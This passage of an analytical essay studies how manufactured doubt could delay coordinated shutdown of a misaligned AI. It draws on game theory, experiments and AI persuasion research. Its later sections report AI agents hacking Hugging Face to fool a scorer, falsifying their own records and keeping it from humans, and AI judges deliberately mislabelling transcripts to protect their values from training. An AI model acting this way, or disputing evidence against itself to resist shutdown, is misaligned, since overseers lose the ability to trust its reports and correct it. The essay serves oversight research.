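| 80% needed | 50% | A quarter hear "invincible", the rest hear "80%" |
| 60% needed | 40% | Half hear "80%", the rest hear "60%" |

A party that hears "invincible" can work out that the regime has a 56% chance of being vulnerable. Even if everyone else attacked, its chance of success would be no higher than that, and it needs 60%, so it stays at home. When the true figure is 80%, a quarter of the parties therefore stay at home, and the other three-quarters are too few to win.

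The parties that hear "80%" realise this. They could win only if the true figure were 60%, which they think is 35% likely, so they don't attack either. When the true figure is 60%, half of the parties hear "80%" and stay out. The other half know the true figure, but they also know that they are too few to win without the rest. Nobody ever attacks, although no party heard a figure more than one step from the true one.

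If the defender had to tell everyone the same thing, he would do much worse. He is vulnerable with probability 90%, but he could send the message "invincible" in only some of those vulnerable states, with a combined probability of up to about 15%. Beyond that, a party hearing it would think an attack worthwhile. (This assumes, as Li and colleagues do, that parties attack whenever they could reasonably expect to benefit.) In Edmond's numerical examples, by contrast, the regime gained more from biasing a shared signal than from biasing individual ones. Whether private messages are more dangerous than public ones therefore seems to depend on how much the manipulator controls.

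In Li and colleagues' model, the defender is the only source of information and commits to his rule for sending messages before he learns the regime's strength. The parties can't compare messages. If one that heard "invincible" talked to one that heard "80%", both would know that the true figure was 80%. Because these assumptions favor the defender, the paper is best read as an upper estimate of what manipulation could achieve, and as a reason for the parties to compare what each has heard.

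### When jamming fails

In slides for a talk, *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, Kyriazis and Lou (2025) find that whether manipulating information helps regimes survive depends on how much attackers must sacrifice to attack. If the sacrifice is small, some regimes manipulate information, but exactly the same regimes survive as would have without manipulation. If it is intermediate, manipulation saves some regimes. If it is very large, the regime has no need to manipulate.

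Kyriazis and Lou's result for low attack costs conflicts with Edmond's. In his model with proportional costs, manipulation helps the regime even when attacking costs almost nothing, as long as information is precise enough for the regime to manipulate at all. The two models seem to disagree about regimes that are barely strong enough to survive. In Edmond's model, all of them exaggerate their strength. In Kyriazis and Lou's, when the cost of attacking is low, the citizens' cutoff is so far above these regimes' strength that reaching it would cost them more than they gained, so they report honestly. Only stronger regimes, which would have survived anyway, exaggerate, and the wavering citizen's belief about the chance of success is the same as it would have been without manipulation.

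If Kyriazis and Lou are right, keeping the cost of acting low defends against manipulation, as cheap substitutes for CFCs may have done. But this defence weakens as information becomes more precise, because manipulation fails over a narrower range of costs. That range shrinks to nothing when information is almost perfectly precise, so they agree with Edmond that manipulation then becomes fully effective.

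Their results are also less settled when larger distortions take more resources. An April 2025 version of Kyriazis and Lou's slides stated as a proposition that manipulation always works if the first small distortion takes almost no resources. By July they listed this as a conjecture.

Another possible defence is a rival messenger. In 2011, Edmond considered an opposition that secretly pushes the reports citizens receive in the opposite direction from the regime. This opposition made regimes easier to overthrow, but in his examples a regime with cheaper propaganda still gained from manipulation when reports were precise enough.

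Lukyanov and Makhmudova focus on the contest between messengers and assume that citizens take every report at face value. Neither messenger makes any effort when the regime is certain to fall or certain to survive. Between these extremes, both make more effort as citizens' information becomes more precise, because citizens then respond more strongly to it. In their summary, Lukyanov and Makhmudova write that a regime on the brink of collapse refrains from propaganda while the opposition does not. But in the case they solve fully, with a cost parameter of 0.5, both sides make the same positive effort at that point and their distortions cancel out. The full solution is probably the better guide, though it covers only one value of that parameter and quite credulous citizens.

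An honest critic who publishes counter-evidence might therefore neutralise a manipulator when it matters most, but only if the critic cares as much about the outcome and can influence people with as little effort. An outside testing group might not manage this against an AI that writes with almost no effort.

### Doubting strength and doubting guilt

The citizens in these models all want the regime gone and only doubt whether they can remove it. The companies and governments able to cut off an AI might often know fairly well how many of them had to act, but doubt that the AI was misaligned. A manipulator would then dispute the misalignment, while the regime in the models exaggerates its strength.

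In *When Can Citizen Communication Hinder Successful Revolution?*, Shadmehr and Bernhardt study a kind of doubt closer to the one at issue here. A revolution in their model succeeds only if two citizens both revolt. Neither is sure that it would improve on the present regime, but each has some private information about whether it would. A citizen who revolts alone is punished.

In this situation a citizen may sensibly revolt even if her own information is slightly unfavourable, because her choice brings about a revolution only if the other citizen also revolts, and he will revolt only if his information is favourable. The same reasoning makes the earlier calculation for ten parties who must all act less discouraging. If a mildly sceptical company would lose little by acting alone, it can reasonably act, because its decision completes the cut-off only when the nine others have also seen reason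 to act.

In models where citizens are uncertain only about the regime's strength, sharing information always makes a successful revolt more likely. Shadmehr and Bernhardt find that sharing makes a successful revolt less likely when the present regime is bad enough, because citizens who were inclined to revolt may learn that the alternative is worse. When the regime is good enough, sharing makes a revolt more likely, because only strong evidence could persuade anyone to join.

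Most companies that use an AI would presumably start out preferring to keep it. If so, they resemble citizens under a good regime in Shadmehr and Bernhardt's model, and comparing evidence should make them more likely to act together against a misaligned AI. Among parties already inclined to shut the AI down, comparing evidence could prevent a shutdown. That need not be a mistake, because the AI might not be misaligned. In the model, sharing information always leaves the citizens better off.

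The basic global game can also be adapted to doubts about guilt. Let θ now be a known share of parties that must act, and let g be the probability, on the evidence, that the AI is misaligned. Each party sees g with a small error, and stopping a misaligned AI is worth 1 to it. A party exactly at the cutoff has no idea whether most of the others have seen stronger or weaker evidence, so it treats every possible share of them acting as equally likely. It therefore thinks the chance that enough will act is 1 − θ. Acting is worthwhile if g × (1 − θ) is at least c, so joint action requires:

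g > c / (1 − θ)

If g is 1, this is the earlier condition that θ must be below 1 − c. For the cloud company from earlier, c is 0.1, so its threshold for acting alone is 10%. The threshold rises to 25% if 60% of the parties have to act, and to 50% if 80% have to act. The company's original estimate was 15%, so in either case it would have kept the servers on before any campaign began.

In this version, unlike the original game, nobody acting is also a stable outcome, however strong the evidence, because no party gains by acting alone. In the original, the regime might be so weak that a single attacker could topple it, and that possibility is enough to get the others to act. This version needs something else to prompt them, such as a party known to act on strong evidence whatever the others do.

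Some results carry over well to doubts about guilt. Reducing the burden of acting, c, still helps, since halving it halves the required evidence. A campaign can still work by changing what parties believe about each other. Suppose a company is 90% sure that an AI is misaligned. If c is 0.6, the company will hold back unless it thinks the chance that enough others will join is at least 67%, so a campaign can stop it just by reassuring the others. If c is 0.1, an 11% chance is enough, and the same campaign would probably fail.

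Signal jamming applies to AI with more qualifications. In Edmond's model, the regime's exaggeration is hard to discount because the regime knows its own strength and adjusts the exaggeration to match. A misaligned AI that did not know it was misaligned would be more like the worker who does not know his talent. If it contested accusations exactly as an innocent AI would, the parties could allow for that. The claims of an AI that knew it was misaligned would be harder to discount, but none of these papers calculates how much it could gain when the parties doubt its guilt. The finding that very precise information favours the manipulator may not hold for AI, because the parties would also learn from precise evidence of guilt whether they ought to act.

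Li and colleagues' result is the least likely to apply, because the AI would not be the only source of evidence about itself. Developers, outside testers and customers would all have their own. The number of parties matters too. The citizens in Edmond's model are too numerous to meet, but the heads of a dozen companies and agencies could quickly compare their evidence if law and commercial secrecy allowed it. They would then be closer to the single decision maker in Edmond's model, whom the regime cannot fool.

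They could also use a pledge that, like the Montreal Protocol, binds nobody until enough have joined. A company would then pay only if the cut-off succeeded, so it should sign whenever g exceeds c. The cloud company's threshold would return to 10%, however many others were needed. A campaign could still stop the company from signing by lowering its estimate to 8%, but no longer just by making the other companies look hesitant. The company might still prefer to stay out and let the others bear the cost, unless staying out carried a penalty like the ozone treaty's trade restrictions.

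## Experiments on how people respond to doubt and to AI-written argument

The parties in a global game work out exactly what to do from their own evidence and what they expect the others to do. Real people may be more generous or more confused than that. Experimenters can test this by giving volunteers money and a shared danger, and changing only what the volunteers know about the danger.

### A danger point that nobody can locate

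Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which represented cuts in emissions. A player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip the group bought earned each player €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each player lost €15. Players first announced non-binding pledges, then chose how many chips to buy.

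Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only a range around 150, and a computer picked the number at random afterwards.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

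The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the last three rows, only one of the thirty groups had any chance of escaping, and it was 7%.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp break between the second row and the third. Suppose the other players have brought the total close to the top of the range. If the range is ten chips wide, one more expensive chip cuts the chance of the loss by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the player who buys it. It costs her only €0.95, after the €0.05 it earns her. If the range is twenty chips wide, the same chip cuts the chance by five points and is worth €0.75, so she does better to keep her money. In general, buying the chip pays only if the range is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of a chip:

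15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

Past that point, a purely selfish player should contribute nothing. The students were less selfish and usually bought some of the cheap chips, but they still lost.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss is much less harmful. The same researchers had found in a 2012 experiment that it did not affect cooperation. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, it still averages €15, and a group with 149 of the 150 chips it needs can still prevent the whole loss by adding one more. When the threshold is uncertain, any single chip is unlikely to make the difference, so each player can tell herself that hers won't matter.

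Doubt about whether an AI is misaligned differs a little from both because it lowers the average loss. In the game, when the threshold is known to be 150, a player's fair share of 15 chips costs her €5.25 net. If she cares only about her average winnings and expects the others to do their part, she should contribute as long as she thinks the danger is more than 35% likely to be real. If the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155, she should buy all her chips only if she thinks the danger is more than about 63% likely to be real. A little doubt about how much the group must do therefore makes doubt about the danger more effective at discouraging contributions. Companies that all thought an AI was dangerous could still disagree about how many of them would have to withdraw, or how capable the system could become before withdrawal stopped working.

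In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether better evidence could rescue a group that had started badly. The participants were 240 people at an Australian university, in groups of six. Each player had $40 and contributed $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell below a threshold, everyone in it lost 90% of their remaining money. Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120, and thirty knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, ten of those thirty learned that it was between $84 and $156, and another ten learned that it was between $108 and $132.

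Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold contributed at least $120, compared with three of the ten that stayed uncertain, four of the ten that got the vague warning, and seven of the ten that got the precise one. The precise warning clearly raised contributions, though with so few groups, the difference between seven and three reaching $120 could be chance. The vague warning made no significant difference. Even after the precise warning, only two groups reached $132, the amount that would have made a group safe, at $22 per person.

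This is fairly bad news for anyone relying on a late warning shot to bring companies together. An interested party might not have to refute the warning, as long as the warning stayed vague. The odds would also be harder to judge than in these games, where players knew that every value in the range was equally likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did especially badly when they didn't know the odds either, though *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites other work that found no significant difference. The first paper also found that it helped for players to signal early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

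Unlike students playing for a few euros, governments can sometimes hire inspectors or punish a country that breaks a pledge. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties like the ozone treaty's trade restrictions for dangers too uncertain to frighten people into cooperating.

### False balance, consensus and inoculation

The players in the threshold games were told the truth about how little they knew, whereas manufactured doubt makes people think that experts know less, or agree less, than they do. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that about 97% of climate scientists who publish on the subject agree that people are causing global warming, while the public has estimated that figure at between 57% and 67%. It suggests that one reason for the gap is the prominence of "fake experts", who seem qualified but are not. Of the 105 people listed as signing a 1995 declaration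 against the consensus, many worked in unrelated fields and 12 denied having signed it.

In the first of that paper's two experiments, reading a news article that gave contrarians and climate scientists equal space lowered people's estimates of how much scientists agree. Warning people beforehand about the misleading technique prevented this. Psychologists call such a warning inoculation because it exposes people to a weak form of a bad argument so that they can resist the full version.

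Warning an audience may protect it from a science denier better than adding more experts does. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three laboratory experiments in which people watched a discussion of vaccination between a science denier and advocates of the scientific consensus. Adding advocates so that they outnumbered the denier did not detectably protect viewers, but telling viewers in advance that a balanced discussion can mislead reduced the denier's influence. The participants were mostly students, so a less educated audience might respond differently.

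Telling people the scientific consensus corrects their beliefs about what experts think much more than it changes what they want done. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov and colleagues gave such a message to some of about 10,500 participants. The message improved their estimates of scientific agreement by nearly half a standard deviation, but it raised their own belief in climate change by about a tenth of a standard deviation or less and did not directly increase their support for public action.

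Inoculation also wears off. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), Maertens and colleagues followed people who had played a game that teaches common misinformation tactics. Players who were tested regularly stayed protected for at least three months, probably because each test was a reminder. Without those tests, the protection was no longer detectable after two months. A company that wanted to protect its staff would have to repeat the training several times a year.

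These methods would be harder to use for AI than for climate. Experts disagree about how likely misalignment is, so an honest statement of the consensus would be short and not very helpful. Inoculating people against false arguments also requires some way to tell them from true ones. Without one, a warning that an AI may dispute the evidence against it could lead officials to ignore an AI that had correctly spotted a flaw in a test.

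### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 British volunteers and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, volunteers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

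The researchers tried hard to make the human competitors strong. They held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited back roughly the top tenth. They recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, and paid them for about eight hours of research each. They also hired professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The best performers could win £1,000.

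| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points on average. Among volunteers who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

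The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at a debater's length and speed. It normally wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With those limits on length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of people and AIs, the average number of claims strongly predicted persuasiveness. This doesn't prove that making more claims caused the greater persuasiveness, since the slower AI also gave people more time to think.

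In the fourth experiment, volunteers could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, an AI raised the average donation by 21p, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by less than 7p.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the volunteers again in September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also could not detect any remaining effect on donations.

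A campaign for delay might succeed even if its effects were short-lived, since it could repeat its arguments before each decision. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect or whether people get tired of them.

### What makes a model persuasive, and the cost to accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already studied why some models persuade better than others. They tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Tailoring arguments to a person's views and background, which many people fear most, added less than one point to the persuasive effect. Training a model with ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were about the same size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points.

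The researchers also trained a second AI to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. When it chose the replies, the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older and much larger GPT-4o. Someone without access to the best models could therefore still use a persuasive one.

Offering plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It was 27% more persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Personal stories and appeals to moral values were less persuasive. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI using the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by about 16 points, and that nearly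 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. An AI could therefore rely on accurate claims, chosen as selectively as the propagandist's in the simulations described earlier, and perhaps be nearly as persuasive.

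In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. People who pride themselves on following the evidence may be just as easily misled if they can't check it.

### The same methods can correct false beliefs

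AI persuasion has also moved people towards the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked believers in conspiracy theories to explain their reasons, and had an AI respond with specific evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

*Just the Facts* (2026) removed possible causes of this effect one at a time. Only forbidding the AI to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments made a credible difference. Under that restriction, 5.7% of those who had leaned towards believing a conspiracy theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 16.5% in the ordinary version. Telling the AI to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut the number of claims by about a third, but did not detectably weaken the effect. So the number of claims may matter less when an AI can answer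 the particular reasons a person has given.

This gives some hope that an AI working for a regulator could answer an AI that disputed evidence of its own misalignment. But the debunking experiments used conspiracy theories that the researchers already knew to be poorly supported, and the researchers told the AI to argue for the correct side. In later work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, Costello and others found that AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. A regulator would have to decide which side to argue before the AI could help, and manufactured doubt is meant to prevent that decision.

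### From volunteers to officials

None of these experiments tested officials, engineers or company directors deciding whether to switch off an AI. Knowledge may protect them somewhat from persuasion. In the 2026 study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew relatively more. The difference is modest, but the better-informed volunteers were still mostly amateurs, and an engineer who has read the test logs has far more information than someone who follows the news about immigration.

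Officials also have more at stake than volunteers in an experiment, who lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy. An official who shuts down a useful service has to defend the decision. This might make officials more careful with an AI's arguments, but it might also make them welcome a reason to wait. Agreeing to wait is a smaller step than changing sides, so experiments that measure whether people change sides could underestimate how easily an AI could cause delay.

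The numbers do not transfer directly to the cloud company in the earlier example, which kept its servers on after its estimate of misalignment fell by seven percentage points. A 13-point shift in agreement with a policy is numerically larger, but it measures how strongly people feel, while the company's estimate measures how likely it thinks misalignment is.

The way organisations make decisions could remove some of AI's persuasive advantage. Committees often work from written submissions and give each side time to reply. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that conversation with an AI was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. An AI would lose the advantages of conversation and speed if a board asked for short written arguments and gave a human critic a week to check them. But officials who use an AI assistant every day have many more conversations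 with it than any volunteer in these experiments did, and may trust it more than they would trust a stranger.

### When an AI argues in its own defence

People usually discount an accused party's claims of innocence. It is unclear whether they would do the same with an AI, because no published experiment seems to have had an AI dispute evidence of its own misalignment in front of people who could restrict it. Existing experiments are only partial substitutes for such a test.

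Knowing that an argument comes from an AI seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared chatbots that introduced themselves as human with chatbots that said they were AI, and found them equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. However, *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites a study in which people found AI-written messages in favour of vaccination more persuasive than human-written ones unless the messages were clearly labelled as AI.

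Knowing what the AI is trying to do may matter more, but the results conflict. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably make it less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), labelling a campaign chatbot as AI did little by itself, but telling people about its intent and instructions made it less persuasive. Participants also thought worse of the campaign and its sponsor. The results may differ because a sponsor's instructions give people a reason to think the facts are slanted, while a bare warning of persuasion does not. If so, people would discount an AI's defence of itself when they understood what it stood to gain, but they might not if the same argument reached them as a routine summary of test results.

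*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment closest to a real shutdown decision. In it, 85 people completed tasks with a small humanoid robot called Nao and could then choose whether to switch it off. The robot begged some of them not to and said it was afraid. Those people were more likely to leave it on, although the robot was obviously pleading for itself. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported that they took about three times as long to decide. They hesitated longest when the robot had behaved like a machine until then, perhaps because the plea surprised them.

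Nobody had accused Nao of anything, and it asked for pity without offering evidence. Its listeners lost nothing by doing what it asked. An experiment closer to the case of an AI disputing evidence of its own misalignment would give safety engineers a real evaluation report with a rebuttal, and vary only whether they believed the rebuttal came from the AI under test, its developer or an independent scientist. Some of the rebuttals would have to be correct, because engineers who rejected every rebuttal would also shut down AIs that had done nothing wrong.

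## AI systems as producers and readers of the evidence about AI

AI systems help produce many of the evaluation reports that engineers read in 2026. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents misbehaved in simulated jobs, such as helping the founder of a failed company pay back his investors. In each run, an AI auditor acted out the scenario with the agent under test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then read the transcript and classified what the agent had done. People devised the scenarios and read the most striking transcripts, but the published rates depend on GPT-5.5's classifications.

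GPT-5.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. It judged that GPT-5.5 had altered company records to hide evidence in 13 of 20 runs, so it did not clear itself, but a stricter judge might have counted more. The error bars that Lynch and colleagues published account for the small number of runs, but not for mistakes by the judge.

AI judges score experiments, but according to Lynch and colleagues, developers also increasingly use them to reward or penalise other models in training and to flag suspicious actions by agents as they work. An AI's verdict can therefore determine whether a person ever looks at a transcript.

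An AI's misleading verdict may be due to error, bias or intent. An AI that loses half of a dataset and draws the wrong chart has made an error. If its mistakes tend to favour one side, it is biased, even if it isn't trying to help that side. It misreports intentionally if it does so because of the effect it expects the report to have. A regulator who relied on the verdict might lose as much time in each case, but only intentional misreporting would be manufactured doubt.

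### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account of the agents' behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

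From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular flaw and was told that any other approach would fail. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken in that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some, while looking for ways to cheat, found that they could leave messages for one another. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had joined in and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

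The agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They broke into Hugging Face, and most of those involved in the attack seem to have hoped to learn there how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not running any such check.

Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none of those agents did. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Many of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why.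 Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### What the investigators could see

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigators would answer seven questions about the incident, covering dates that OpenAI chose. They would not look into whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

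OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no fee but accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which they value at about $400,000. They also say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

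The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They ended up spending six, over three visits, because the records were incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What became clear |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | That agents had collaborated, but not how complete the records were |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | How agents reasoned about ethics, and that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
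| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who had organised the work, what the joint projects were, and that agents had falsified records |

OpenAI had assembled the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete these transcripts were. They had a nearly complete copy of the agents' message board, so they took a random sample of messages and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to a transcript they had been given. OpenAI later found six of the 15, and a larger check suggested that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

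Like the suspicious policy maker in the earlier example of selective sharing, the investigators knew roughly how much material there should have been, so they could correct for what was missing. After OpenAI supplied a much larger set, they repeated the test with 100 messages and found the likely author of all but one.

The new transcripts showed that "PHASEONE", a word in many of the messages, usually referred to an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. The investigators had thought it was a stage of a joint project. They also learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, apparently for an automated scorer rather than human readers. Greenblatt recalled in a thread on X that the team reached a decent understanding of many of these matters only on the last day of the last visit.

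Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the early transcripts to mislead. It invited the investigators back twice and gave them the data they used to correct their first drafts. But a search for signs of a break-in will miss much of the planning that led to it. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, even a careful report would have left out who organised the agents. The investigators warned in their first draft that it could not support confident conclusions. Anyone who wanted to delay a decision could have quoted that honest warning accurately.

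Even at the end, many transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, so they might have been able to alter the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely but can't rule it out.

### GPT-5.6 Sol as the reader

The transcripts were about as long as 10,000 novels, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed agents of their own. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators had no access to the other, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

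GPT-5.6 Sol made some plain errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings. Greenblatt described their output as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

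The most serious omission concerned the falsified records. An early search for deception missed them, and the investigators found them only in follow-up work. They then searched specifically for this conduct and found it in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Even that search missed cases they already knew about.

Most of these failures look like mistakes because they didn't consistently help anyone. For instance, the investigators' search found the writers of only three messages, while OpenAI's found the writers of six. The mistake made OpenAI's early dataset look less complete than it was.

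Other failures consistently favored the agent being analyzed. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The model's analysis did not clearly identify this as malicious and deceptive. A second analysis then suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the agent had approval from "the board". This was the message board where the agents were planning the attack, so the approval came from other participants.

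The investigators also worry that GPT-5.6 Sol exaggerated how impressive and well organised the agents were. A model trying to play down the incident would be unlikely to do that. Both tendencies make sense if the model accepted the agents' descriptions of themselves. This bias would be unintentional, but it could still make misconduct look more innocent than it was.

Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them or deliberately misled them. The model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and they thought reading about such cooperation might encourage more of it. They noticed no specific lie but were not confident they would have noticed one. Greenblatt adds that the team had no strong reason to expect the analysing agents to sabotage the investigation.

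Earlier testing gives some grounds for suspicion. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model cheated often enough that METR's measurement of its ability depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. However, breaking rules to do better on its own tasks is weak evidence that the model would lie on behalf of other agents when it stood to gain nothing.

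How much a decision maker should trust a clean report from such a reader depends on how often the reader catches real deception. Suppose the cloud company from earlier, which puts the chance of misalignment at 15%, asks an AI to search an agent's logs for deliberate deception, and the AI finds none. Assume that a misaligned agent would have left such evidence and that the reader never raises a false alarm. If the reader catches 80% of real cases, the company's estimate should fall to about 3%. If it catches only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 12%, which is still above the company's 10% threshold for a shutdown. The reader would have to catch at least 37% of cases before a clean report could justify keeping the servers on. GPT-5.6 Sol's first search for deception missed the falsified records, so the company should not assume that its own reader catches that many.

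Albergotti concludes that using AI to defend against AI had a real test and failed it, which seems a little harsh. Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had, so the practical alternative was a much less thorough account. However, they think that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors.

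Some of their findings are therefore more secure than others. A person can check what a particular message says, and the investigators manually checked the claims they considered most important. But the figure of 700 attackers and the finding that agents very rarely reasoned about deceiving people both come from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts. The second finding would be reassuring if correct, but a model biased toward the agents could have missed such reasoning, and the investigators acknowledge that stronger examples may exist.

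### Judges that know what a verdict is for

The investigators could not test GPT-5.6 Sol's motives. Lynch and colleagues came closer to testing motives with an experiment on AI judges. They used 18 transcripts in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction to help with either experiments designed to distress AI systems or mass surveillance. A judge had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

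Lynch and colleagues changed only what they told the judge about how its answer would be used. In the standard version, they told the judge that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way. In the reversed version, they said developers would do this with transcripts labelled "compliant". In a third version, they did not tell the judge how the labels would be used.

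In the standard version, Claude judges gave the wrong answer in 62% to 86% of calls. Claude Mythos Preview was wrong in 86% of calls in the standard version, 17% in the reversed version and 28% when no consequence was stated. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3% when the consequence was reversed. In some cases the judge acknowledged in its written reasoning that the literal answer was "non-compliant", then chose the other label because the truthful one would train away behaviour the judge thought was right.

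An AI's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect what produces its answer, so the reversal is better evidence than the judges' stated reasoning. If the judges had only misread the transcripts, they should have been wrong about equally often whatever the label would be used for. Some also exploited loose wording in the question, for instance by treating an ethical refusal as compliance with a higher rule, but that can't explain why their error rate depended so strongly on the stated consequence. The judges' answers were intentional at least in the sense that they depended on what the answers would do.

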